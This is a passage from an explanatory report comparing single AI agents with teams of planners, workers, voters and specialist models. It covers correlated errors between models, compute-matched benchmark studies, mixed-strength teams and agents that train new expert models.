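The puzzle suited the method. The right split was obvious, because each move is one step. The next move depends only on the strategy, the position and the last move, so no worker needs a long history. Each step has one right answer, so software can count votes by comparing text. All the steps are alike, so the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required vote lead in advance. An ordinary program can solve the puzzle, so it tested reliability rather than expertise. MAKER used copies of one general-purpose model,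 with no domain specialists and no planner to work out the split.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which means discovering a plan. They say the central question is whether there are important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps, or for which finding the split takes too much computing. Voting inside a subtask can't correct a bad split. If the planner forgets to ask whether the patent is valid, more votes on the other five questions won't fix the omission, and if its plans are right 90 percent of the time, the team can't be right more often than that. The researchers had agents propose and vote on splits for multiplying large numbers, with results they call promising. But multiplication has known rules for dividing the work. Two good plans for the battery decision might use different subtasks and wording, so another model would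 have to decide whether they agreed.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Most of MAKER's errors were random slips. When GPT-4.1 mini attempted the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. Voting among copies of a model doesn't fix errors caused by a missing fact, because every copy lacks that fact.

Suppose that 3 of the 5 percentage points of error come from a blind spot that all three voters share. The majority is then right 96.9 percent of the time instead of 99.3, and all six parts succeed 82.7 percent of the time instead of 95.7. Adding voters could not raise the accuracy of a single part above 97 percent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in its model of voting, the error rate has such a floor whenever errors are positively correlated.

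*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how much language models share errors. In one public set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In another set, covering 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys probably explain part of this. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. A second model may therefore become a less independent check as models improve.

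Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates what this costs a panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is about:

- k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine general-purpose models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 percent for independent voters. The panel did no better than its best member. People also disagree about many of these sentences, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations.

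The results in law are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but some of those right answers were surely lucky guesses, and a planner would still need a way to identify the correct answer.

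Other studies find that different models check each other better than copies do. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 generalist models check answers to nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from another model family. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled their own way of solving the problem. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) found that models from different families disagreed on 17.5 percent of questions in a legal test, compared with 11.4 percent for models from the same family.

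Models from different families can still make many of the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model shared more errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The gain from replacing the original judge with a second-stage auditor ranged from 3 points, where the two models' errors were most alike, to 10 points, where they differed most. The paper compared only six combinations, but its finding is consistent with the others. A developer should measure which errors two models share before relying on one to check the other.

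Separately trained specialists might therefore check each other better than copies do, but fine-tuning a common base model may add little independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Those two judges had the same training procedure, so the errors of specialists trained on different domains would probably differ more. Even a model built specifically for judging can share errors with general models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 health answers that such a model had graded wrongly. Three general models gave the same wrong grade 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent.

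Voting among specialists, unlike voting among copies of one model, also lets models that know less about a question outvote the one that knows most. Suppose a chemist model is right 95 percent of the time on yes-or-no chemistry questions, and a lawyer model and an analyst model are each right 60 percent of the time. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right only 81.6 percent of the time. For voting to help, the team needs several models trained differently in the same field, so a developer has to train several times as many specialists.

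### Judging an answer in an unfamiliar field

A planner that doesn't know chemistry has to decide whether to accept a chemistry model's answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models judging without a reference answer as solving the problem again, with the judge working out its own answer and accepting the candidate if the two match. In *S2J* (2025), models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, although models often misjudged answers to problems they could solve. If a planner needs the specialist's knowledge to judge its answers, there is much less reason to have a separate specialist.

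A model judges answers well when it is given the correct one. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98 to 100 percent agreement with a human grader in that case. A model without the correct answer usually accepts a plausible one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of why a request had been denied, counting an explanation as valid if changing the facts it named would get the request approved. When three models rated whether the reasons given were correct, they gave high marks to 84 to 89 percent of the explanations. A valid explanation had only a 56 to 62 percent chance of getting a higher rating than an invalid one, where guessing would give 50. When the models rated whether the suggested change would work, that chance rose to 97 and 92 percent for two of them and 67 percent for the third. A planner may therefore do better to ask what would follow from an expert's answer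 than whether the answer is correct.

Tests avoid the problem because running one is often easier than finding the answer. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes much less work than solving it. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic and less on questions of specialist science, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. In the battery case, the company can build cells with 1.5 percent of the additive and measure how long they last. The planner can read the result without any chemistry, but it has to make sure the test measures the right thing. Laboratory tests also take time and money.

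A formal proof is an even stronger check, because software called a proof assistant verifies every step by fixed rules. A planner can therefore accept a theorem it does not understand. But the software doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user needed. For example, a proof that a contract's payment formula never gives a negative amount doesn't establish that a court would enforce the contract. Proof assistants also can't check answers to most questions in law, medicine and business, because those questions have no formal statement.

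When no test or proof is available, the planner can consult a second specialist, preferably one that uses a different base model and answers before seeing the first reply. If each specialist is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and both are wrong in only 0.25 percent. A disagreement is a reason for the planner to look further, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Human experts also disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave the 1 considered a missing section of the law decisive. Three language models gave the answer 5.5 or 6, so a planner that averaged their scores would have seen no sign of the examiners' disagreement.

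Calibrated confidence lets the planner judge a specialist by its record instead of its reasoning. A specialist is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. Suppose a chemistry model is right 95 percent of the time overall. It is sure about four-fifths of the questions and gets 98 percent of those right, compared with 83 percent of the rest. If the planner sent only the unsure fifth to a human chemist who always got them right, accuracy would rise to 98.4 percent.

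The consistency of a model's answers is a poor substitute for calibration. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier research in which methods that measure confidence by consistency did worse than chance at detecting errors that models repeat. Calibration requires questions with known answers in the specialist's field, and another model can supply only some of those answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of true answers needed. If measuring a chemistry model's reliability would take 1,000 questions graded by chemists, using a planner that is no more accurate at chemistry as the judge could reduce that to 500 at best.

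## Single agents and teams compared under equal conditions

Planning, voting and checking all use extra computing, so a team may beat a single agent only because it uses more computing. *PACE* illustrates this with debate experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025). Five agents answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, the debaters were right 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for one agent answering once. But a majority vote on the five answers they gave before debating was right 74.7 percent of the time, so the improvement came from having five answers, and the debate reduced it.

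### What a fair comparison has to match

Tools and prompts are the simplest things to match between a single agent and a team. If only the team can search the web, it may do better just because it can search. If researchers spend weeks on the team's prompts and write one line for the single agent, the comparison partly measures the effort they put into the prompts.

Computing is harder to match because it has several forms. *PACE* lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to tools or checking programs. An experiment can't usually equalize all of them, since workers running in parallel may finish sooner while using more tokens. *PACE* therefore proposes a rule that doesn't require exact equality:

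- To show that a team's structure helps, the single agent must have at least as much of the resource and still do worse.
- To show that it does not help, the single agent must have no more of the resource and still do at least as well.

Anthropic's internal evaluation, in which the team could use more tokens, can't show by this rule that the structure itself helped.

Reading other agents' messages also uses tokens. Suppose K agents work for T rounds, and in every round after the first, each reads the others' latest messages. The number of single answers that would use the same number of tokens is:

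- KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the share of the tokens used for a single answer that are output rather than input. With five agents, two rounds and r = 1/2, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 single answers, so the five-answer vote beat it with about a quarter of the tokens.

*PACE* also audits nine published studies. Of 123 team results that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat repeated answers from one model. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points behind baselines with repeated answers or matched budgets. In a separate experiment, *PACE* split the evidence for each question among the agents, so they had to communicate. The debaters did worse than random guessing among four options, which suggests that needing to share information does not make agents good at sharing it.

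### The Google and MIT experiments

The broadest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT published in December 2025 and later revised. They gave every system the same tools and task prompts and compared five designs:

- **Single agent:** one model does everything in one loop.
- **Independent agents:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
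- **Central planner:** a planner directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- **Peer debate:** three agents exchange answers for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a planner directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages.

The researchers tested nine generalist models, three each from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano to GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5). They ran all nine in five designs on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations. They also ran eight models in the five designs on two more benchmarks, which added 80 configurations and brought the total to 260. Except in a small experiment with mixed teams, all the agents in a team ran the same model, so these were teams of role agents.

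| Benchmark | Single agent | Central planner | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (central planner) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (peer debate) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (peer debate) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
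| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

On Finance Agent, the central planner's score was 80.8 percent higher than the single agent's, a gain of 28 percentage points. On PlanCraft, every team design scored 39 to 70 percent lower than the single agent. On the other four benchmarks, the best team scored within 4 points of the single agent.

The mean change across all team designs and benchmarks was −0.3 percent, but this depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. By a rough calculation from the published results, it would be about −15 percent without Finance Agent and about +10 percent without PlanCraft. The mean is therefore a poor guide to how a team would do on a new task.

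### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The execution traces help explain the difference. In one PlanCraft task, the single agent had to make a diorite wall. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The central planner divided the same job among three workers. One looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, and the third did the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two workers only added messages to write and read.

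In one Finance Agent task, a single agent searched for news about a merger and then looked through company filings one step at a time, but its search was too narrow. In the team, one worker covered regulation and news, another covered company filings, and a third covered the effects on operations. The planner then combined their findings. The team could search more broadly because the workers did not have to wait for one another.

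The researchers conclude that dependence between steps matters more than difficulty. They rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex, at 0.41 for Finance Agent and 0.42 for PlanCraft on a scale from 0 to 1. But they based those ratings partly on how much using teams had hurt performance on each benchmark, so the ratings are not independent evidence. The traces are more convincing, and they also suggest that a better planner could have avoided much of the loss on PlanCraft by giving the whole task to one worker. The battery maker's decision includes both independent and dependent steps, since the chemist and the lawyer can start separately but later need each other's answers.

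### How much the coordination cost

The table gives averages across the experiments. A turn is one round of reasoning and response, and the last column compares successes per token with the single agent's.

| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Extra turns | Successes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0.63 |
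| Peer debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.35 |
| Central planner | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.20 |

The central planner needed nearly four times as many turns to reach almost the same success rate as one agent. From these averages, the researchers fitted a formula for the number of turns with n agents:

- turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times the single agent's average. The exact number is unreliable because it is extrapolated from a few small teams. The prediction also applies only to agents working on the same task, so it doesn't rule out a planner calling two or three specialists at a time from a pool of thousands.

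The overhead figures also suggest that the systems did not use equal numbers of tokens. The researchers say that all systems had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per task. But a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debaters taking three steps in each of three rounds could take 27, and the central planner's workers could take 45. The single agent and the central planner had almost equal success rates, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, which implies that the planner's team used about three times as many tokens.

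If so, the losses on PlanCraft are strong evidence against using teams for that kind of task, because the teams used more computation. The gain on Finance Agent is less certain. Dividing the search among workers probably helped, as the traces suggest, but a single agent with 45 steps might have closed part of the gap.

### Does coordination stop helping above 45 percent?

The study's best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. This is plausible because an agent that already solves 80 percent can gain at most 20 percentage points from teammates, while the overhead of coordinating them stays the same.

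The number comes from a regression, an equation that relates a system's score to properties of the model, the benchmark and the team. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

- 0.040 − 0.236 × b

Here b is the single-agent baseline, measured in standard deviations above or below its average. The effect falls to zero when b is 0.17, slightly above average. The researchers convert this to a score of about 45 percent, but it should be above 46.6 percent, the average single-agent score in their results. The 0.040 estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data don't locate a threshold precisely.

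The researchers also applied two stricter statistical tests. One groups the results by benchmark, because the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks and so are not independent. The other corrects for testing 19 effects at once, since some would look significant by chance. In the table, values below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

| Effect on the score | Ordinary test | Grouped by benchmark | Corrected for 19 effects |
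|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Baseline combined with number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Team efficiency combined with number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| Number of tools | under 0.001 | 0.172 | under 0.001 |

Only the effect of the single-agent baseline passes both tests. It is positive, so systems of every design tend to score higher where a single agent does well. The 45 percent threshold depends on the combined effect of the baseline and the number of agents, which fails both tests, yet the researchers call the threshold their best-supported result. Their claim that coordination is a greater drawback on tasks with many tools fails when results are grouped by benchmark.

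More direct support comes from 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark in software repair or command-line work. The 45 percent rule reportedly predicted correctly whether a team would help in 15 of them (94 percent). In the published scores, the single agent solved at least 45 percent of the tasks in seven pairings, and it beat all four team designs in six of those, which would be unlikely if all five designs were equally good. In the other nine pairings, the best team always beat the single agent. This is weaker evidence because choosing the best of four teams, each tested on 20 tasks, gives the teams four chances to win by luck.

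A high single-agent score is a good reason to doubt that a team will help, but there are exceptions. Peer debate raised the Workbench score by 3.5 points from a baseline of 62.9 percent, while the central planner lowered the Terminal-Bench score from a baseline of only 34.4 percent. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems at least as important as the single-agent score.

The full equation correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of the configurations not used to fit it. It did worse with newer models. On web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid would win for all three models, but a central planner or peer debate did best. The best teams scored 48 to 50 percent, compared with 45, 36 and 34 percent for the three single agents, so teams still helped with stronger models on this benchmark.

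### What the "error amplification" figures measure

Two other figures from the study, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a central planner, can't mean that these agents fail that many times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed on 53 percent of tasks, so even agents that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

The researchers calculated these figures from the tokens in execution traces to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, such as repeating a step after a misunderstanding. They separately put the ratio of the teams' task failure rates to the single agent's at only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, according to the overhead table, independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, while the central planner's failure rate was almost the same as the single agent's.

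The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 still suggests that a planner catches problems that independent agents pass on. But error amplification had no significant effect on scores after controlling for the other measures of coordination. These figures are separate from the theoretical failure bound in the previous section.

### Teams of strong and weak models

In another experiment on web research, the researchers mixed models of different strengths. This part of the study is closest to the proposal that a large planner should direct small, cheap workers, although the small models were generalists.

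| Models | Strong planner, weak workers | Weak planner, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

Strong workers with a weak planner did better than weak workers with a strong planner in all three families, which suggests that the strength of the workers mattered more. The differences are only 2 to 5 points, so each could be due to chance, but they all point the same way. This is some evidence against designs that spend most of their money on the planner. A small specialist might still be a strong worker in its own domain, but this experiment didn't test that.

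Mixed teams with a central planner scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. One of these mixed teams, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 workers, scored only 17 percent, even though both models were strong. Mixed teams that debated without a planner scored an average of 2 points higher than the single-model teams, mostly because of their stronger members.

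The paper's Claude results are inconsistent. A chart gives the uniform Claude team 32 percent instead of 43. If 32 percent is correct, both mixed Claude teams would outscore it, and the average deficit would shrink from 12.6 to about 9.4 points.

The samples are small. Four benchmarks had 50 to 100 tasks per configuration, and the two software benchmarks had only 20, so their scores are typically uncertain by 20 points either way. A main reason for using a team is that one agent's context window can fill up, but a budget of a few thousand reasoning tokens is too small to test this. Companies have since replaced most of the models. The researchers did not tune prompts for each model, and they leave teams with domain-trained models to future work.

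### Do gains shrink as models improve?

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They took the original results from the papers that introduced older role-agent teams and repeated the tests with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last two columns, calculated from their scores, give the share of the single agent's errors that the team eliminated.

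| Team and test | Older model, alone → team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone → team | Errors eliminated, older | Errors eliminated, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, programming | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63% | 31% |
| Self-collaboration, programming | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33% | 6% |
| Debate, school mathematics | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35% | 13% |

Smaller gains in percentage points are unsurprising, because a model that is already right 90 percent of the time has little room to improve. But the teams also eliminated a smaller share of the remaining errors. Part of the decline could be due to who produced the results, since the older ones came from the teams' developers and the newer ones from Gao and colleagues.

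Gao and colleagues did not give teams and single agents equal budgets. Across nine datasets, teams generated about 2 to 22 times as many tokens as single agents and read up to 220 times as many. The teams' small gains with the newer model are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the value of teamwork. Teams did consistently better on AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the study. On about 80 percent of all examples, the team and the single agent were either both right or both wrong.

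These results suggest using a team only when one agent is likely to fail. Gao and colleagues built a system that passes requests between a single agent and a team in this way, and report that it improved accuracy by 1.1 to 12 percent.

### Results with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela, whose information-theory argument an earlier section described, gave single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested four general-purpose models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. All the agents in a team ran the same model, without tools. The table averages the scores over the models and question sets.

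| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Planner, workers in sequence | Planner, workers in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models produced no useful reasoning, so that comparison is not very informative. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent had the highest average. Debate nearly matched it at higher limits, but the planner with sequential workers stayed about 4 points behind. For these questions, dividing the work lowered scores more than giving several agents the whole question did.

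The limits were maximums, and single agents often used less. On one question set with a 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many reasoning tokens working alone as it did in the sequential team. Matching a team with fewer tokens is a stronger result for the single agent than matching it with the same number.

The averages don't show one case in which a team did better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, debate scored 47.0 percent on the harder question set at 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9 percent for the single agent. The single agent reached 45.5 percent when Tran and Kiela asked it to consider different interpretations before answering. Most of debate's lead may therefore have come from more thorough thinking, which a single agent can do when prompted.

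### Newer tests, including one that favors teams

Tran and Kiela's teams followed fixed patterns, whereas Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that automatically design or adjust teams of agents. They compared these systems with a single model that answered five times and took a majority vote, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The single model usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. GPT-5 with voting also beat the best teams of GPT-4o agents while using less than half as many tokens. The main exception was very difficult mathematics, where teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro agents made significant gains.

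Jwalapuram and colleagues then built 588 problems that should suit a team. Each provides tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and the task is to find which investor could first or last have reached a profit or loss target. The calculations for each investor are independent until the final comparison. The automatically designed teams still did worse than voting. A team designed by the researchers did better than voting, except with GPT-4o. In that team, one agent converted the problem into a fixed format, and others extracted prices and calculated results for each investor in parallel. Ordinary software assigned the work and made the final comparison. The workers were role agents, so the team succeeded because the task was divided well, not because of domain training. It also depended on the researchers knowing the structure of the problem beforehand, whereas a planner facing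 an unfamiliar task would have to discover that structure.

*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) compared a planner-led team with a single agent after an automated search had improved both. With the same total number of model calls, the single agent's success rate rose by 9.7 percentage points and the team's by 11.2. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. In another version, where the team could use two to three times as much computing, both succeeded on 73.9 percent of tasks.

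*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports the clearest recent result in favor of a planner. On data-analysis tasks with GPT-5.5, the planner-led team was more accurate than the single agent but made 4 to 16 times as many model calls. Giving the single agent a larger budget recovered only a small part of the team's gain. The agent took about one action on average, then repeated an answer until the budget ran out. In 50 to 86 percent of runs, that answer was the same one the agent had given before looking at the data.

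The planner helped by requiring the workers to return particular pieces of evidence. Giving the single agent more calls did not make it use them well. The planner's advantage is real, but it may not require several agents, since a harness that rejected any answer without new evidence might make a single agent investigate too. The study found this benefit only where the single agent was not already investigating.

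### Tests with domain-trained models

No published test seems to compare a planner directing domain-trained language models with a single generalist given the same tools and computing power. The controlled comparisons above used generalists, mostly as role agents. ToolOrchestra had three specialists in its pool, but its planner almost never called them.

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, although no planner divided the questions. It tested 23 models, four of them trained for science, on difficult science questions and combined them by routing, voting or having another model judge the answers. It also compared the general Llama 3.1 8B with a physics model and a chemistry model built from the same base. The general model did better in every field, and its lead was largest in physics and chemistry. Each specialist correctly answered some questions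 that the general model missed, but these were spread across all fields rather than concentrated in its own.

Larger pools of models usually did worse than their best member, even though a pool voted using several answers from each of its models and the best member voted only among its own five. The few gains came mostly from pools of models in the same family. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that developers have to test a specialist before relying on its label. However, the specialists in the direct comparison were small and the tests were broad science questions, so the results don't show how a team would do on a task like designing molecules, where chemistry training has helped more.

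*TeamMedAgents* (2025) compared teams built from the medical model MedGemma 4B with teams built from its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 4B. The medical teams scored 9.4 percentage points higher on average and 16.6 points higher on licensing-exam questions, but 4.7 points lower on questions about medical images. This is evidence that domain training can improve the workers in a team. The paper also claims that domain training amplifies the benefits of teamwork, but MedGemma tends to beat Gemma when each works alone, so the difference between the teams could come entirely from better individual answers. All the workers on the medical teams shared a specialty, so no planner had to combine different fields.

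*SEAgent* (2025) trained separate agents to operate individual computer programs. These specialists did better than a generalist trained on all the programs from the start. *SEAgent* then distilled the specialists into one model and trained it further across the programs, and this new generalist outperformed the specialists' combined results. The comparison did not use equal amounts of training, but it shows that specialists can be useful for training a single model, even when a team of them is not the best final system.

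## Whether a collection of experts can handle unfamiliar tasks

In the comparisons so far, researchers knew what the tasks were about when they assembled the team of experts. A general agent also has to handle tasks nobody planned for, such as an export-control problem that arises halfway through the battery decision.

### A testable definition of generality

Drexler defines general intelligence as the capacity to learn and apply "an indefinitely broad range" of knowledge and capabilities, including engineering design and scientific inquiry. No finite test could confirm that. A more practical definition is that a team is general to the extent that it succeeds on tasks its developers did not foresee when they chose the experts. A test could work like this:

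1. The developers fix the list of experts, the tools and the planner's instructions on a certain date.
2. People who have not seen the list submit tasks from their own work.
3. The team does the tasks without human help. If it trains new experts, the time and cost count toward its total.
4. A single generalist with the same tools and budget does the same tasks.

The deadline matters because a team may be able to learn what it lacks. A team that needs two weeks to train an expert in export controls passes if the decision is due in a month but fails if the decision is due tomorrow.

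Tasks can be unfamiliar in different ways, and a team might handle some of them but not others.

| What is unfamiliar | Example | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The combination of fields | A question about battery chemistry and patent law, for a team that has never combined them | Plan well |
| The field | Export controls, for a team without a trade lawyer | Notice the gap and fill it |
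| The rules | A machine or game without instructions | Learn by trying things |

### Fifty experts and 19,600 combinations

The simplest argument that a collection of experts can be general is that they can be combined in many ways. Fifty experts form 19,600 groups of three (50 × 49 × 48 / 6), so a developer who trains 50 models can attempt 19,600 kinds of three-field problem without training a model for each. A fifty-first expert adds 1,225 groups, one for each pair of existing experts.

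This is a good argument against training a separate model for every kind of problem, but not against a generalist, because a single model that covers the same 50 fields has the same 19,600 combinations available. The argument also depends on the planner being able to use any group it is given. The ToolOrchestra planner is some evidence that this is possible, since it made sensible use of models it was not trained with.

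With thousands of experts, the planner also has to find the right ones. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a region. A neural network could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and software could then pick the services nearest to the task. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbors among more than 10 million embeddings in milliseconds, so the size of the collection is not an obstacle. But this kind of search returns the nearest services even when none of them fits the task. For the export-control question, it might return the patent lawyer, and the planner would have to recognize the mismatch.

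### When a problem comes apart

Combining experts works best when the parts of a problem affect one another only weakly. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called systems with this property nearly decomposable. *Orchestrating Intelligence* cites Simon (1962), *The Architecture of Complexity*, for the general theory behind teams of specialized models. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes his two main propositions, that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. The rooms of an office building are a standard illustration. A temperature change in one room hardly affects the next room within a few minutes, but over a day each room responds to the average temperature of its neighbors.

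A small calculation shows why the strength of the connection matters. Suppose one expert designs an engine and another designs the frame that carries it. The engine must weigh 100 kilograms plus 5 percent of the frame's weight, and the frame must weigh 100 kilograms plus 5 percent of the engine's. The right answer is 105.3 kilograms each. If the experts ignore each other, both answer 100, and after they exchange results once, both answer 105. If the percentages are 80 instead of 5, the right answer is 500 kilograms each, but the experts reach only 180 after one exchange and 457 after ten. An agent with both rules in one context window can solve the two equations together.

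Weak connections are not always safe either. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that the 1962 paper does not deal with non-linear systems, in which a small difference can have a large effect. Patent law has many thresholds where this happens. If a patent covers concentrations from 2 percent up, a change from 2.0 to 1.9 percent may decide the case, even though it makes almost no difference to the chemistry. An aggregate summary such as "about 2 percent" would hide that change from the lawyer.

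### Making experts on demand

A fixed list of experts will always have gaps. Drexler proposes a second layer of services that create new experts, backed by broader and slower systems that carry out AI research. If this works, the collection has no fixed limit. *Orchestrating Intelligence* predicts that the time needed to create and integrate a specialist will shrink from months to hours where "performance metrics are good".

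*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests part of this. It gives an AI agent a target benchmark and a small base model, which has learned only to predict text. The agent has to train the model to do well on the benchmark without using its test questions. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions that the base models' developers had trained to follow instructions. Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow tasks with a clear score.

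*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives detailed results for one base model, Qwen3-4B. In the table, the agent is the generalist GLM-5.2 using a method called Meta-Train.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by the agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.0% | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.1% | 64.7% | 82.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1% | 45.7% | 70.1% |
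| HealthBench (health conversations) | 0.0% | 22.5% | 29.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.9% | 28.2% | 33.3% |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 0.4% | 19.8% | 49.2% |

The agent prepares a model for one benchmark at a time, while the official version is a single general model used for all of them. So a generalist of the same size beat the specialists on five of these six tests, and also on competition mathematics, where the agent's model scored zero. The exception is function calling, which has a strict format and an automatic check. The GPQA result is weaker than it looks, because guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent and much of the improvement over the base model may come from learning to answer in the right format.

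The method is also unreliable. With another base model, SmolLM3-3B, the same agent and method left function calling at its starting score of 6 percent. *AutoTrainess* (2026) consistently improved agents' results on *PostTrainBench* by giving them reusable instructions, drawn from human experience, for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation.

Someone had already chosen the target and built the test for these agents, which would not be the case on an unfamiliar task. To produce an export-control expert, an agent must first decide what the expert should know, find trustworthy material and write questions with correct answers. The agent is also a capable generalist, and for a single decision it could usually read the regulations faster than it could train an expert. Training makes more sense for a kind of question that will come up thousands of times and so will not stay unfamiliar.

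Belova and colleagues describe entries in the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest of abstract visual puzzles, that trained very small models from scratch on only the examples for the task at hand. These models did surprisingly well, which Belova and colleagues take as a sign that general intelligence may not require enormous models. However, each puzzle came with worked examples, which few unfamiliar jobs provide.

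### Does the planner have to be the general agent?

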